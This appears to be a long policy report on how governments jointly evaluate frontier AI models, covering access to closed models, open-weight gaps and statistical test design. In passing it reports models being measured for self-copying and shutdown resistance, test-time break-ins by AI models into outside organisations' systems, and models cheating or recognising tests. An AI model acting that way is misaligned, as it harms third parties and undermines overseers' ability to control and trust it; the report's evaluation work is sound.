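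For cyber misuse, the governments want harder tests and better accounts of how attackers would use AI. Some developers say their evaluations can no longer rule out a high level of risk. In biology and chemistry, a person may not be able to act on the information a model provides, so the priority is uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task, along with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

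Loss of control is the least settled, because researchers are still working out what to measure. They have begun to measure components, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer or resists being shut down. Bengio and colleagues treat the results as early evidence about those components, not as a sign that current systems could cause a full loss of control. They call assessing this risk more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. A year earlier, Song and colleagues reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, with views ranging from implausible to likely within several years.

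The Network's own list of open questions is of a different kind. After the San Diego meeting, the AI Security Institute published five of them in February 2026:

- Should evaluations use risk models, like the four stages of the fraud?
- What should evaluators prioritise?
- What information should they share, and what should they hold back?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, and not just models?

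None of these questions concerns a particular danger. Members have since written papers on some of them, with Canada covering information sharing, France covering priorities and Singapore covering systems. The EU AI Office's safety unit also contributed to the series, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the paper from Canada's industry ministry (ISED).

### Priorities when resources are short

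The French paper comes from INESIA, which brings together four public bodies: France's cybersecurity agency, the research institute Inria, PEReN, and the national testing laboratory LNE (LNE, 2025). According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the paper first advises evaluators to settle what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests, go deeper only where they find a signal, and state the limits of what they did.

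The cost of testing is a strong reason to follow this advice. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. A single run of one benchmark on a frontier model can cost $2,829. Few institutes could afford such tests for every model, language and risk on their list.

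It can be dangerous to stop testing after a quick test finds nothing. Suppose an institute thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and its quick test would detect the skill 60% of the time if it were there and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is still about 9%. That might be acceptable for a nuisance but not for a weapon, so the institute should be slower to rely on a clean result from a quick test when the possible harm is severe.

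European Union law adds to the pressure by requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks, and every required test costs money. The EU's AI Office and the Commission's research centre co-wrote a paper on how to get useful information about risk without an excessive burden, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). Irregular, a security company that contributed to the paper, lists its three conditions in *Science Policy Forum Paper*. An evaluation must provide meaningful information about the risk, no less burdensome evaluation can work equally well, and the information must be worth the cost. A quiz about scams fails the first condition, however little it costs.

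### Testing systems as well as models

Singapore's institute notes that people rarely use a model on its own. They use a system, a product that adds company data, filters, memory or tools to a model, and each addition changes what can go wrong. A model on its own may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy and an agent may pay the wrong refund. Singapore AISI therefore wants evaluators to use a system as its customers do, with the same tools and filters, but to keep the test away from live services. It finds that pass/fail scores are often insufficient for agents, and recommends also checking which steps an agent completed and whether it did what it reported.

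The AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean non-profit, paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Its *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that participants most often wrote test data for the particular use, and rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark data except to check the content of public-facing applications.

The more closely a test fits one hospital's software, the less another country can learn from the result. This is a drawback for joint research, and Singapore AISI lists comparability among the problems it has not solved. The argument for such tests is also stronger for accidents than for misuse. A hospital's patients depend on the system the hospital bought, but a criminal can build a different one from the same model and leave out the filters. Institutes that worry about misuse still need to know what the underlying model can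 do at its best, which they cannot learn by testing one finished product.

### The pull of what is easy to score

An objection to any common agenda is that ten governments can most easily agree on tests that all of them can run, and those tend to be the ones a computer can mark. The Network's members partly concede this in their guidance, where they warn that the decision to automate can push evaluators towards constructs that are "readily machine-scoreable". Yet that guidance, the first document the members completed together, is about automated tests. They left out safeguard tests, propensity tests, uplift studies, agents, and assessments that need specialist expertise, and so excluded most of the evidence that bears closely on harm.

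That choice is defensible. New evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, and the members say they may cover the other kinds later. Another institute can also repeat a computer-marked test exactly, and being able to check one another's results is much of the reason for working together. An institute in Seoul would find it far harder to check an uplift study with 200 volunteers in Nairobi.

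Still, the objection seems right about the fraud. A computer can score the first stage, collecting personal details, but testing the long conversation requires volunteers in every language. If institutes shared only the automated test, they could establish precisely that a model succeeds at the first stage 80% of the time. The whole fraud might still succeed anywhere between 0% and 80% of the time, and measuring the first stage more precisely would not narrow that range by much. The Network's remedy is to check automated scores against human judgement, which improves the scoring but leaves the other stages untested.

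It would help more if partners wrote out the stages of the harm before looking at any existing benchmark, and set aside part of the budget for the most important stage, even if only two partners can test it. It would also help to publish the full list of stages with every result and mark which stages were untested, so that a minister who reads "80%" can see that it refers to one stage out of four.

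## Getting access to the models

Once partners have a question and the tasks to go with it, they need only computers and money to test an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But the strongest models so far have been closed. Their developers keep the parameters private and decide what outsiders may use, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on.

### What testers can learn at each level of access

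In the earlier test of 100 programs with one known flaw each, suppose a model can exploit 62 of the flaws, but the public product's safeguards block half of all such requests, regardless of difficulty. Testers who use the public product and count refusals as failures will measure a success rate of about 31% and think the model is half as able as it is. That figure is a fair estimate of what a casual user can achieve, but an attacker who gets past the safeguards would succeed 62% of the time.

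| Access to | What testers can learn | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What ordinary users get, and what the product refuses | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| A version with safeguards removed | Roughly what the model can do at its best | How well the real product's safeguards work |
| The model's written reasoning | Why it failed or refused, and whether it suspected a test | Anything the model does not write down |
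| The weights | What happens inside the model, and what further training brings out | How the company's own filters and monitoring work |
| Models used only inside the company | What a model does before the public can use it | How it will behave in the finished product |

Tests for national security risks usually require a version of the model without safeguards, and developers frequently supply one to the American institute, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Removing safeguards also makes comparisons between models fairer. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a Chinese model, which attempted the attacks it was asked to carry out, with American closed models. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, because these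 models might otherwise have scored lower just because they refused more often.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show the public only a summary. If a model fails to exploit a flaw in a program, the full reasoning may show whether it misunderstood the flaw, ran out of time or chose not to try. A tester would draw quite different conclusions about risk from each.

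Researchers who have a model's weights can record its internal activity or train it further to see whether a missing ability appears. Developers of closed models have good reason to refuse to share them, since anyone who steals the weights can keep using the model indefinitely.

Models that only the company's own staff use are the hardest for governments to access, and two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed why these models matter. During the companies' own tests, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organisations. An institute that first sees a model shortly before release gets access too late to study the period of internal use.

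### The days before release

If governments test a model before release, the developer can fix the problems they find before the public uses it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Early testing is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. The developer of a closed model can still repair or withdraw it after release.

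Testers often have very little time. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, provides for government access of "up to 30 days" before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners, but sets no minimum. The draft reportedly allowed 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Thirty days is too short for a study with hundreds of volunteers, because an institute also has to connect its tools, learn how to get the best out of the model, run the tests and check the scores, and the developer still needs time to act on the results.

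The test of Kimi K3 shows how testing a model quickly can make the results less precise. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes published their assessment on July 23. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of their cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for the other models. They called the results preliminary. An uncertain result before the weights came out was probably more useful than a precise one in September.

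### Agreements in Britain, law in Europe

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Leading developers had let it test their models before release anyway, but in September 2026 Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

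The Next Web's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from Britain until the US government had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described as a softer stance on international safety work.

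Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days, which is about the time between the two press reports. But Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by September 9, so the institute probably lacked access to that model for more than a month.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act without depending on companies' goodwill, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. So far it has used these powers slowly. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, which the Commission's AI Office found insufficient. It then sent both companies formal requests for information on subjects including security and external evaluation, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

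On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after the powers took effect, there is no public sign that the Commission has compelled a company to open a model for testing.

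The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, while legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies. If it doesn't, European law is weakest for models used only inside companies, and American testers have seen some of those models by agreement. So legal power does not automatically give governments deeper access than a voluntary arrangement, though a company can't end that power when relations worsen.

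### The American mixture

US CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. The agreements cover tests before and after release, including in classified facilities, and experts from other government departments may take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

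Executive Order 14409 added a second route, mainly for cyber risks. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can then give the government early access. The order rules out a mandatory licence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, without any outside check. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor reported industry worries that companies outside the briefings might not join because they know too little about the scheme.

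How voluntary this is remains in dispute. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that ten days after the order, the government used export controls against two Anthropic models, leading the company to withdraw them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The centre is a critic of the administration, but it seems right that a company that had watched this would hesitate to refuse a test. Such pressure still gives testers no right to any particular level of access, such as seeing the model's full reasoning.

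Congress could replace the pressure with law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set clear processes and requirements for frontier models, and suggests that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at part of this. Testers need any such bill to oblige developers to open their models for examination, because a power to restrict a model does not by itself let anyone test it.

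### Why access stops at the border

None of these arrangements automatically gives a partner government access. A developer usually shows a model to one institute under secrecy rules, and the American order lists confidentiality and nondisclosure among its conditions. Most foreign colleagues cannot enter classified facilities. The developer's own government may also object to sharing the model.

On June 12, 2026, the US government issued a directive barring everyone who was not a US national from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos earlier that month, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Some allied governments were already relying on Mythos for their security work, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The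 Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later.

The rules for the next case are unclear. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Even if it allows sharing, the US government gets access first. If it takes the full 30 days and the developer releases the model publicly a week later, a British or Japanese institute has at most one week with the model before its release.

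A government has good reason to want access first, since a model that can quickly find software flaws endangers anyone who has not repaired them. But British and Japanese hospitals also have flaws to repair. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, a foreign ministry official from the United Arab Emirates, similarly asked for trusted partners to be part of the process so that they can apply similar standards.

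### Ways to test together anyway

Partners can avoid the problem by choosing an open-weight model. Each can run an identical copy, and outsiders can repeat the work. But the model will be weaker than the best closed ones, and the partners will learn almost nothing about the safeguards of closed models. When the non-profit SaferAI gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber and risky biology tasks, it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

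Alternatively, the institute with access can run the test for everyone. The partners send their tasks and scoring rules and get back scores, perhaps with transcripts. They must show the host their secret tasks and trust that it tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Who directs the host also matters. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff of the American centre, which by November had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office. A partner that relied on American results would want to know whether that office could withhold any of them.

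Sharing results without the model takes even fewer resources. The institute tells its partners what it found, as far as its agreement with the developer allows. This can be quick enough for an urgent warning. But the partners learn only about what the institute chose to measure, and they cannot repeat the test. A government worried about fraud in Kiswahili, for example, learns little from a model's score on an English-language cybersecurity test.

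A developer can also give several institutes access at once, as in the British and American tests of late 2024. This gives the best evidence, because each institute can try its own methods on the same model and compare results. But joint access takes longer to negotiate, and the risk of a leak increases because more people handle an unreleased model. The UK also found in September that a developer's consent may not be enough if its government objects.

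### How far open models trail closed ones

How much partners lose by using an open model depends on how far it lags behind closed models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months for recent models, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute measures the gap by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their release dates.

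The main test consists of 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from those for people with little security experience to those for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

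UK AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. The upper figure of seven months comes from this comparison. It applies only to the best open model, because V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months before it and was not among the best of its time.

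UK AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune its setup to them. Outsiders cannot easily check that the gap has narrowed, because the 2025 figures come from internal tests and the new ones rest on two open models. The result applies only to cyber skills. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap for models in general at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

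A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber skill that UK AISI has seen, and GLM-5.2 matched a model from before those jumps. Kimi K3, which came out in July and was stronger than GLM-5.2, completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5.

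The delay also grows while the partners work. If they choose the best open model on the day of its release and publish six months later, their cyber results will describe the abilities of closed models that are by then 10 to 13 months old. A minister should read these results as a minimum for what the best current models can do. To help correct for the delay, an institute with access to a current closed model could run the same tasks on it and publish that score alongside the others.

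The delay matters little for some joint work. For example, institutes can check whether they score the same answers the same way without using the newest model. Testing an open model also gives direct evidence about a model that criminals can download, with safeguards they can remove. These tests can also be cheap, which matters to an institute with a small budget. UK AISI estimates that ten attacks on the simulated network cost about $850 with Opus 4.6 and about $12 with V4-Pro at list prices.

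### Does voluntary access make an institute dependent?

Critics say that an institute that depends on companies' goodwill cannot judge them strictly. It might soften or delay a finding, or avoid a test that would embarrass a company, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Taylor (2026) asks in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether UK AISI is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted.

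They also provide much of the counterargument. They consider the institute highly effective and credit it with attracting skilled people to government despite lower pay than in industry. Defenders can add that a company might share less with a regulator, through its lawyers, than its engineers would share with a research partner. For example, the AI Security Institute has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that covers more than testing finished models.

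The events of 2026 do not clearly support either side. UK AISI lost access, reportedly because the American government wanted to go first, and no report links the loss to a finding that a company disliked. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing access. A British law that compelled companies to share their models would strengthen the institute against a reluctant developer, but it would have helped much less in September, when Anthropic would have had to choose between the British and American governments.

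Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute do more work that needs no privileged access, such as researching verification and supporting British testing firms. Several other national institutes already use its open-source testing software, Inspect. More work of this kind would make the next interruption in access less damaging, but it can't replace early tests of the strongest models.

The critics' worry is easier to judge for a particular report than in general. The institute should state what level of access it had and for how many days, whether the developer saw a draft, and whether anyone outside the institute could stop publication. If it doesn't say whether outsiders could stop publication, readers should be cautious about treating a mild finding as good news.

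## Writing a test protocol that several governments can use

Once the partners have access to a model, they need a protocol, a set of instructions precise enough for institutes in Nairobi and Seoul to run the same test and expect the same score. The protocol specifies which questions to ask the model, how to word them, which settings to use and how to score the answers.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a document on automated evaluation, the closest thing governments have to a common guide. The members based it on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. US CAISI released the draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST had announced no final version by early December, so the draft behind the members' first shared guidance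 may still change.

### What the guidance leaves out

The three parts of NIST's draft cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network covers the first two and explicitly leaves out how to interpret results. This is a large gap for joint work because two institutes could follow all of the Network's advice, both measure a pass rate of 40%, and draw opposite conclusions about the danger. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) shows that the third part of NIST's draft deals with statistical analysis, sharing data and qualifying claims, so partners can at least start there.

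The Network leaves out agents, safeguard tests and uplift studies. It also leaves out how to build a new test, because it assumes that evaluators will use existing ones. For agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft, among other sources. NIST is also working on two of the other gaps. In August 2026 it published a draft on how organisations can build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). On November 24 it published a draft on uplift studies, with comments open until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term American agencies now use for advanced AI.) The Network points to no comparable guidance for safeguard tests.

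Even where its guidance applies, the Network mostly asks evaluators to document and justify their choices, without saying what to choose. Two institutes could follow the guidance and still give the model quite different amounts of reasoning time. Partners would do best to treat the guidance as a list of decisions and write a specific value next to each one.

### Selecting existing tests

The Network advises evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of questions or tasks with fixed scoring. Many are included with Inspect, UK AISI's software, or Moonshot, the Singaporean equivalent. For each benchmark, the evaluators write down what it is meant to measure, read some of the questions, and judge whether it actually measures what they need to test (its construct validity).

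They also check the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. If two models score 97% and 98% on 200 questions, the gap is two questions, and another run could easily reverse the order. A very hard benchmark also fails to separate models, because they all score near the bottom. Human scores on the same questions help interpret low results, since a model's 10% could be poor or remarkable depending on what specialists achieve.

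Another danger is contamination. If a model's training data included the test questions, or others in the same format, the model may score higher than it would on new questions. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they have not been exposed to, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported.

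When test questions are private, partners have no published scores to compare their own with. An institute that gets 45% on a private benchmark can't tell whether the model is mediocre or the testing software is faulty. The partners could therefore use a well-known public benchmark to check that every institute's software works, and a private one for the result they intend to publish.

### Scoring answers the same way everywhere

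Scoring is in principle the simple part of the protocol. The Network wants evaluators to use the same criteria, marking scheme and graders for every model, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from the marking rather than the models. If a judge model grades the answers, all the institutes should use the same version of it with the same instructions, and check a sample of its grades against grades given by people.

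The partners also have to agree on how to combine several attempts at the same question, which can affect the score more than anything else in the protocol. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task and gets five attempts at each. Its average success rate is 30%. Counting a task as solved when at least one attempt works, a measure known as pass@5, gives a score of about 83%. Requiring at least three successes gives about 16%.

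All three figures correctly describe the same model. The 83% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can see at once whether a break-in has worked and can easily try again. The average is better for a customer who asks once and trusts the answer. A joint report that gave only "the pass rate" would be close to useless if one institute had used the first method and another the second.

### Identical prompts or tuned prompts

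The hardest choice is whether to use the same prompt (the instructions given with each task) for every model or tune one for each. Suppose two institutes compare models A and B on programs with known flaws. With an identical prompt, A exploits 62% of the flaws and B 48%. The testers see from the records that B often found the flaw but gave its answer in the wrong format. After they tune a separate prompt for each model, A scores 65% and B 64%.

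A government that wants to know what criminals could do with model B should look at the 64%, because a criminal would tune the prompt too. Tuned prompts are generally right for measuring what a model can do at its best. The Network likewise notes that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one.

Partners should use identical prompts when the prompt is part of what they want to test. For example, a hospital that will send the same fixed instructions to whichever model it buys should compare the models on those instructions. Partners should also use identical prompts when checking whether two institutes can reproduce each other's score, because both institutes are testing the same model and a different prompt would only add another possible cause of disagreement.

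Tuning makes the comparison partly a measure of the testers' effort and experience. If one team spent three weeks on model A and another spent two days on model B, a gap between the scores may reflect the extra work. The partners can limit this effect by agreeing in advance to give each model the same number of prompt versions and working days, and the same practice questions. They can't remove it entirely, because a team that has worked with one company's models for two years already knows how those models tend to respond.

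If the budget allows, it seems best to run both versions and publish both sets of scores. In the example, the gap is 14 points with the identical prompt and one point with the tuned prompts. Readers need both pairs of scores to see that most of B's apparent weakness came from the prompt.

Another option is to give every model the same large collection of prompts. *Efficient multiprompt evaluation of LLMs* argues that one template, or a few, may not reflect a model's typical ability, and offers a way to estimate how scores vary across 100 templates without running the full evaluation 100 times. This protects a model's score against one unlucky wording. But the estimate covers only prompts that somebody has already written, and a determined attacker may find a more effective one.

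### Eliciting what a model can do

Capability elicitation includes techniques other than prompting. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several, such as giving the model a code runner or internet access, generating multiple answers and picking the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power.

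Under the British protocol, researchers first set a baseline, so that they can tell what each change adds, and decide how they will analyse the results. They then run a small pilot. They also report techniques that failed, which saves colleagues from trying them again. Reporting failures would be at least as useful between countries as within one institute, because ten teams that don't share theirs will waste money on the same ideas.

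Elicitation has no natural end, since another week of work might always raise the score. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in skill, knowledge and computing resources, which suggests judging the testers' effort against that of the likely attacker. A few days of tuning by a competent person fairly imitates what petty criminals would do to commit fraud, but testers worried about an attack by a foreign intelligence service should assume that the attacker has tried harder than they have.

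Too much tuning on the same questions can also overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly on a 46-item test, and an institute tries 20 equally good prompts. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 64% by luck. If the institute reports that score, it overstates the model's ability by 14 percentage points. On a new set of questions, the same prompt would fall back to about 50%.

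To prevent this, the Network recommends splitting the test items into three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of about two to five items, which testers examine by hand to see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set with 70–80% of the items, on which they try out prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set with 20–30% of the items, which they use only once the tuning is finished, for the score they report.

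Nobody should look at the evaluation set during tuning, and in a joint test this rule has to hold across all the institutes. If each institute makes its own split, a question that Singapore has reserved for the final score may be in Canada's tuning set. Once Canada shares its best prompt, Singapore may be using a prompt that was tuned on questions from its evaluation set, although neither institute broke its own rules. One partner should therefore make the split at random, record how it did so, and send everyone the same three lists.

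### What the split costs

If testers use 4 items of a 200-item test for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score, they avoid scoring on items they have already used. But the score is less precise because it comes from fewer than a quarter of the items.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary by chance if the institute drew a new set of items of the same kind. For a pass rate p on n independent items, it is

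standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error. At a true pass rate of 50%, it is about 14 points on 46 items and about 7 points on all 200. So if the model scores 50% on the 46-item evaluation set, its pass rate on such tasks in general could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. If the limit for calling a model dangerous were 60%, that score would not show whether the model's general pass rate was above or below it.

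Partners can often give up fewer items than this. The Network notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning items is usually what matters. If 150 items are enough for tuning, a test with 2,000 items leaves 1,846 for the final score, with a margin of about 2 points. With only 200 items, the institute could tune on 50 and keep 146 for the score, which reduces the margin to about 8 points but makes the tuning cruder. It could also tune on a different benchmark with similar tasks. If everyone has agreed to use one fixed prompt without tuning, partners have no reason to give up most of the items.

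### How many items a comparison needs

Detecting a difference between two models takes far more test items than most people expect. A power analysis shows how many are needed, and the Network recommends doing one where possible. Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size.

If each model answers its own set of independent items, the number needed per model is approximately

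n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the typical pass rate and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. To tell a pass rate of 50% from one of 55%, the partners need 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,570 items per model. Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of items needed.

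With 46 items per model, the smallest difference the partners could detect with the same power is about 27 points, such as 50% against 77%. With 200 items, it is about 14 points. If a joint report ranks five models that score a few points apart on a test of this size, their order is mostly due to chance.

The partners need fewer questions if they give both models the same ones, because they can then compare the models question by question. A question that both models pass, or both fail, adds no noise to the difference in scores. If the models disagree on 20% of the questions, about 620 shared questions are enough to detect the five-point gap. The partners need more if the models disagree more often, and they won't know how often that happens until they have run a pilot.

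All these formulas assume that the items are independent, but test items often are not. Answers to 20 questions about the same computer program may all depend on whether the model understands that program, so they provide less information than answers to questions about 20 different programs. An institute that reaches 1,570 items by writing ten versions of each question will get a less precise result than the formula indicates.

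### Why repeating items is no substitute for having more

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) criticises the common practice of relying on a single random answer per question, or on settings meant to remove the randomness, because the score then ignores this variation. The Network recommends running each test item several times, as far as the budget allows.

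But repeated trials reduce only one of two kinds of uncertainty. The other comes from the choice of questions, and asking the same question ten times does nothing about it. For n items with k trials each, the standard error is

standard error = √(B / n + W / (nk))

B is the variance between items, which is large when a model does well on some questions and poorly on others. W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. More trials shrink the second term but not the first.

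Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question in one half of a test and a 10% chance of passing each question in the other half. Its average is 50%, B is 0.16 and W is 0.09.

| Test | Answers to score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 46 items, once each | 46 | 14 points |
| 46 items, ten times each | 460 | 12 points |
| 200 items, once each | 200 | 7 points |
| 460 items, once each | 460 | 5 points |

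Collecting ten answers to each of the 46 questions, instead of one, reduces the margin of error by only about 2 points. An institute that used the simpler formula, which treats the 460 answers as if they came from 460 different questions, would report a margin of 5 points instead of the true 12.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) found that some ways of computing benchmark scores produce invalid estimates of uncertainty. They used results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to test a statistical model that separates the effects of items and repeated answers. The statistical model gave correct estimates and measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods.

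Keller and colleagues also distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Joint testers can use this distinction to decide when repeating questions is worth the money. A minister who asks how well a model can break into computers wants to know about similar tasks in general, which takes more questions. Two institutes checking whether their laboratories agree only need to compare results on a fixed list. Since both use the same list, the choice of questions doesn't contribute to differences between their results. The remaining variation is between answers to the same question, and repetition reduces its effect.

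In the example above, two institutes that each ran the same 46 items once could differ by up to about 12 points by chance. If they ran each item ten times, that range would shrink to about 4 points. Princeton University goes further than the Network and wants NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. Its researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models with more than 500 benchmark runs. They point out that two models with the same average can still differ in an important way if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. The requirement may be too strict for a single institute on a small budget, but it seems right for a joint test, because without repetition the partners can't tell whether a difference between laboratories is due to chance.

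Even a carefully calculated margin of error may be too narrow. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the standard formulas predict, especially with agents. Partners should treat the calculated margin as a minimum and check it by repeating the whole run at least once on another day.

### Settings, code and trial runs

Several settings change how a model produces its answers. Temperature controls how much randomness enters each choice of word. Setting it to zero doesn't guarantee the same answer every time, partly because providers process many users' requests in batches, which can slightly change the calculations. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and more effort generally raises scores and costs. Testers must also decide whether to turn the developer's safeguards on or off.

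The token budget, or limit on text per task, is easy to set too low. The AI Security Institute (2026) and Irregular found that recent models need a large budget to show their cyber abilities. If the partners can afford it, they should run a few tasks at two or three budgets and check whether the score is still rising at the highest one.

Once the settings are fixed, the partners write the code that sends the questions and scores the answers. The Network recommends numbering each version in three parts, such as 1.0.0. The first number changes when the test's design changes significantly, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for corrected errors. If Kenya reports a score from version 1.2.0 and France one from 2.0.0, a reader can see that the two are probably not comparable. Correcting an error can also change a score, so the partners should rerun at least part of the test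 after every change. Writing the code in separate modules lets an institute connect a new model without changing the scoring.

The first run should be small. Evaluators try a few items, check that the software records everything, look for obvious faults, and then run larger trials before the full run. The Network suggests also checking at this stage that results are broadly in the expected range. This catches gross errors, but it can also create a bias. If testers look for faults only when a score surprises them, they will correct the errors that caused surprising scores and miss those that confirm what they already believed. Reading a few random transcripts from every run, whatever the score, helps prevent this and takes little effort.

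An average score is not enough for another institute to check the work. These are the records to keep:

- The exact model version, the provider and the dates of the run.
- The version of the code and of the list of items.
- Every setting, the full text of the prompts and the scoring rules.
- Complete logs of what the model received and produced, along with the judge model's logs if there was one.
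- A label on each run that states whether it was for finding errors, for tuning or for the final score.
- The prompts and settings that the testers tried and rejected, with the reasons.

Without the last two, nobody can tell whether the published score came from the first run on the evaluation set or was the best of six. They are tempting to skip because they don't affect the result. Testers also check the logs for signs that a model cheated or recognised the test.

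### When two institutes get different scores

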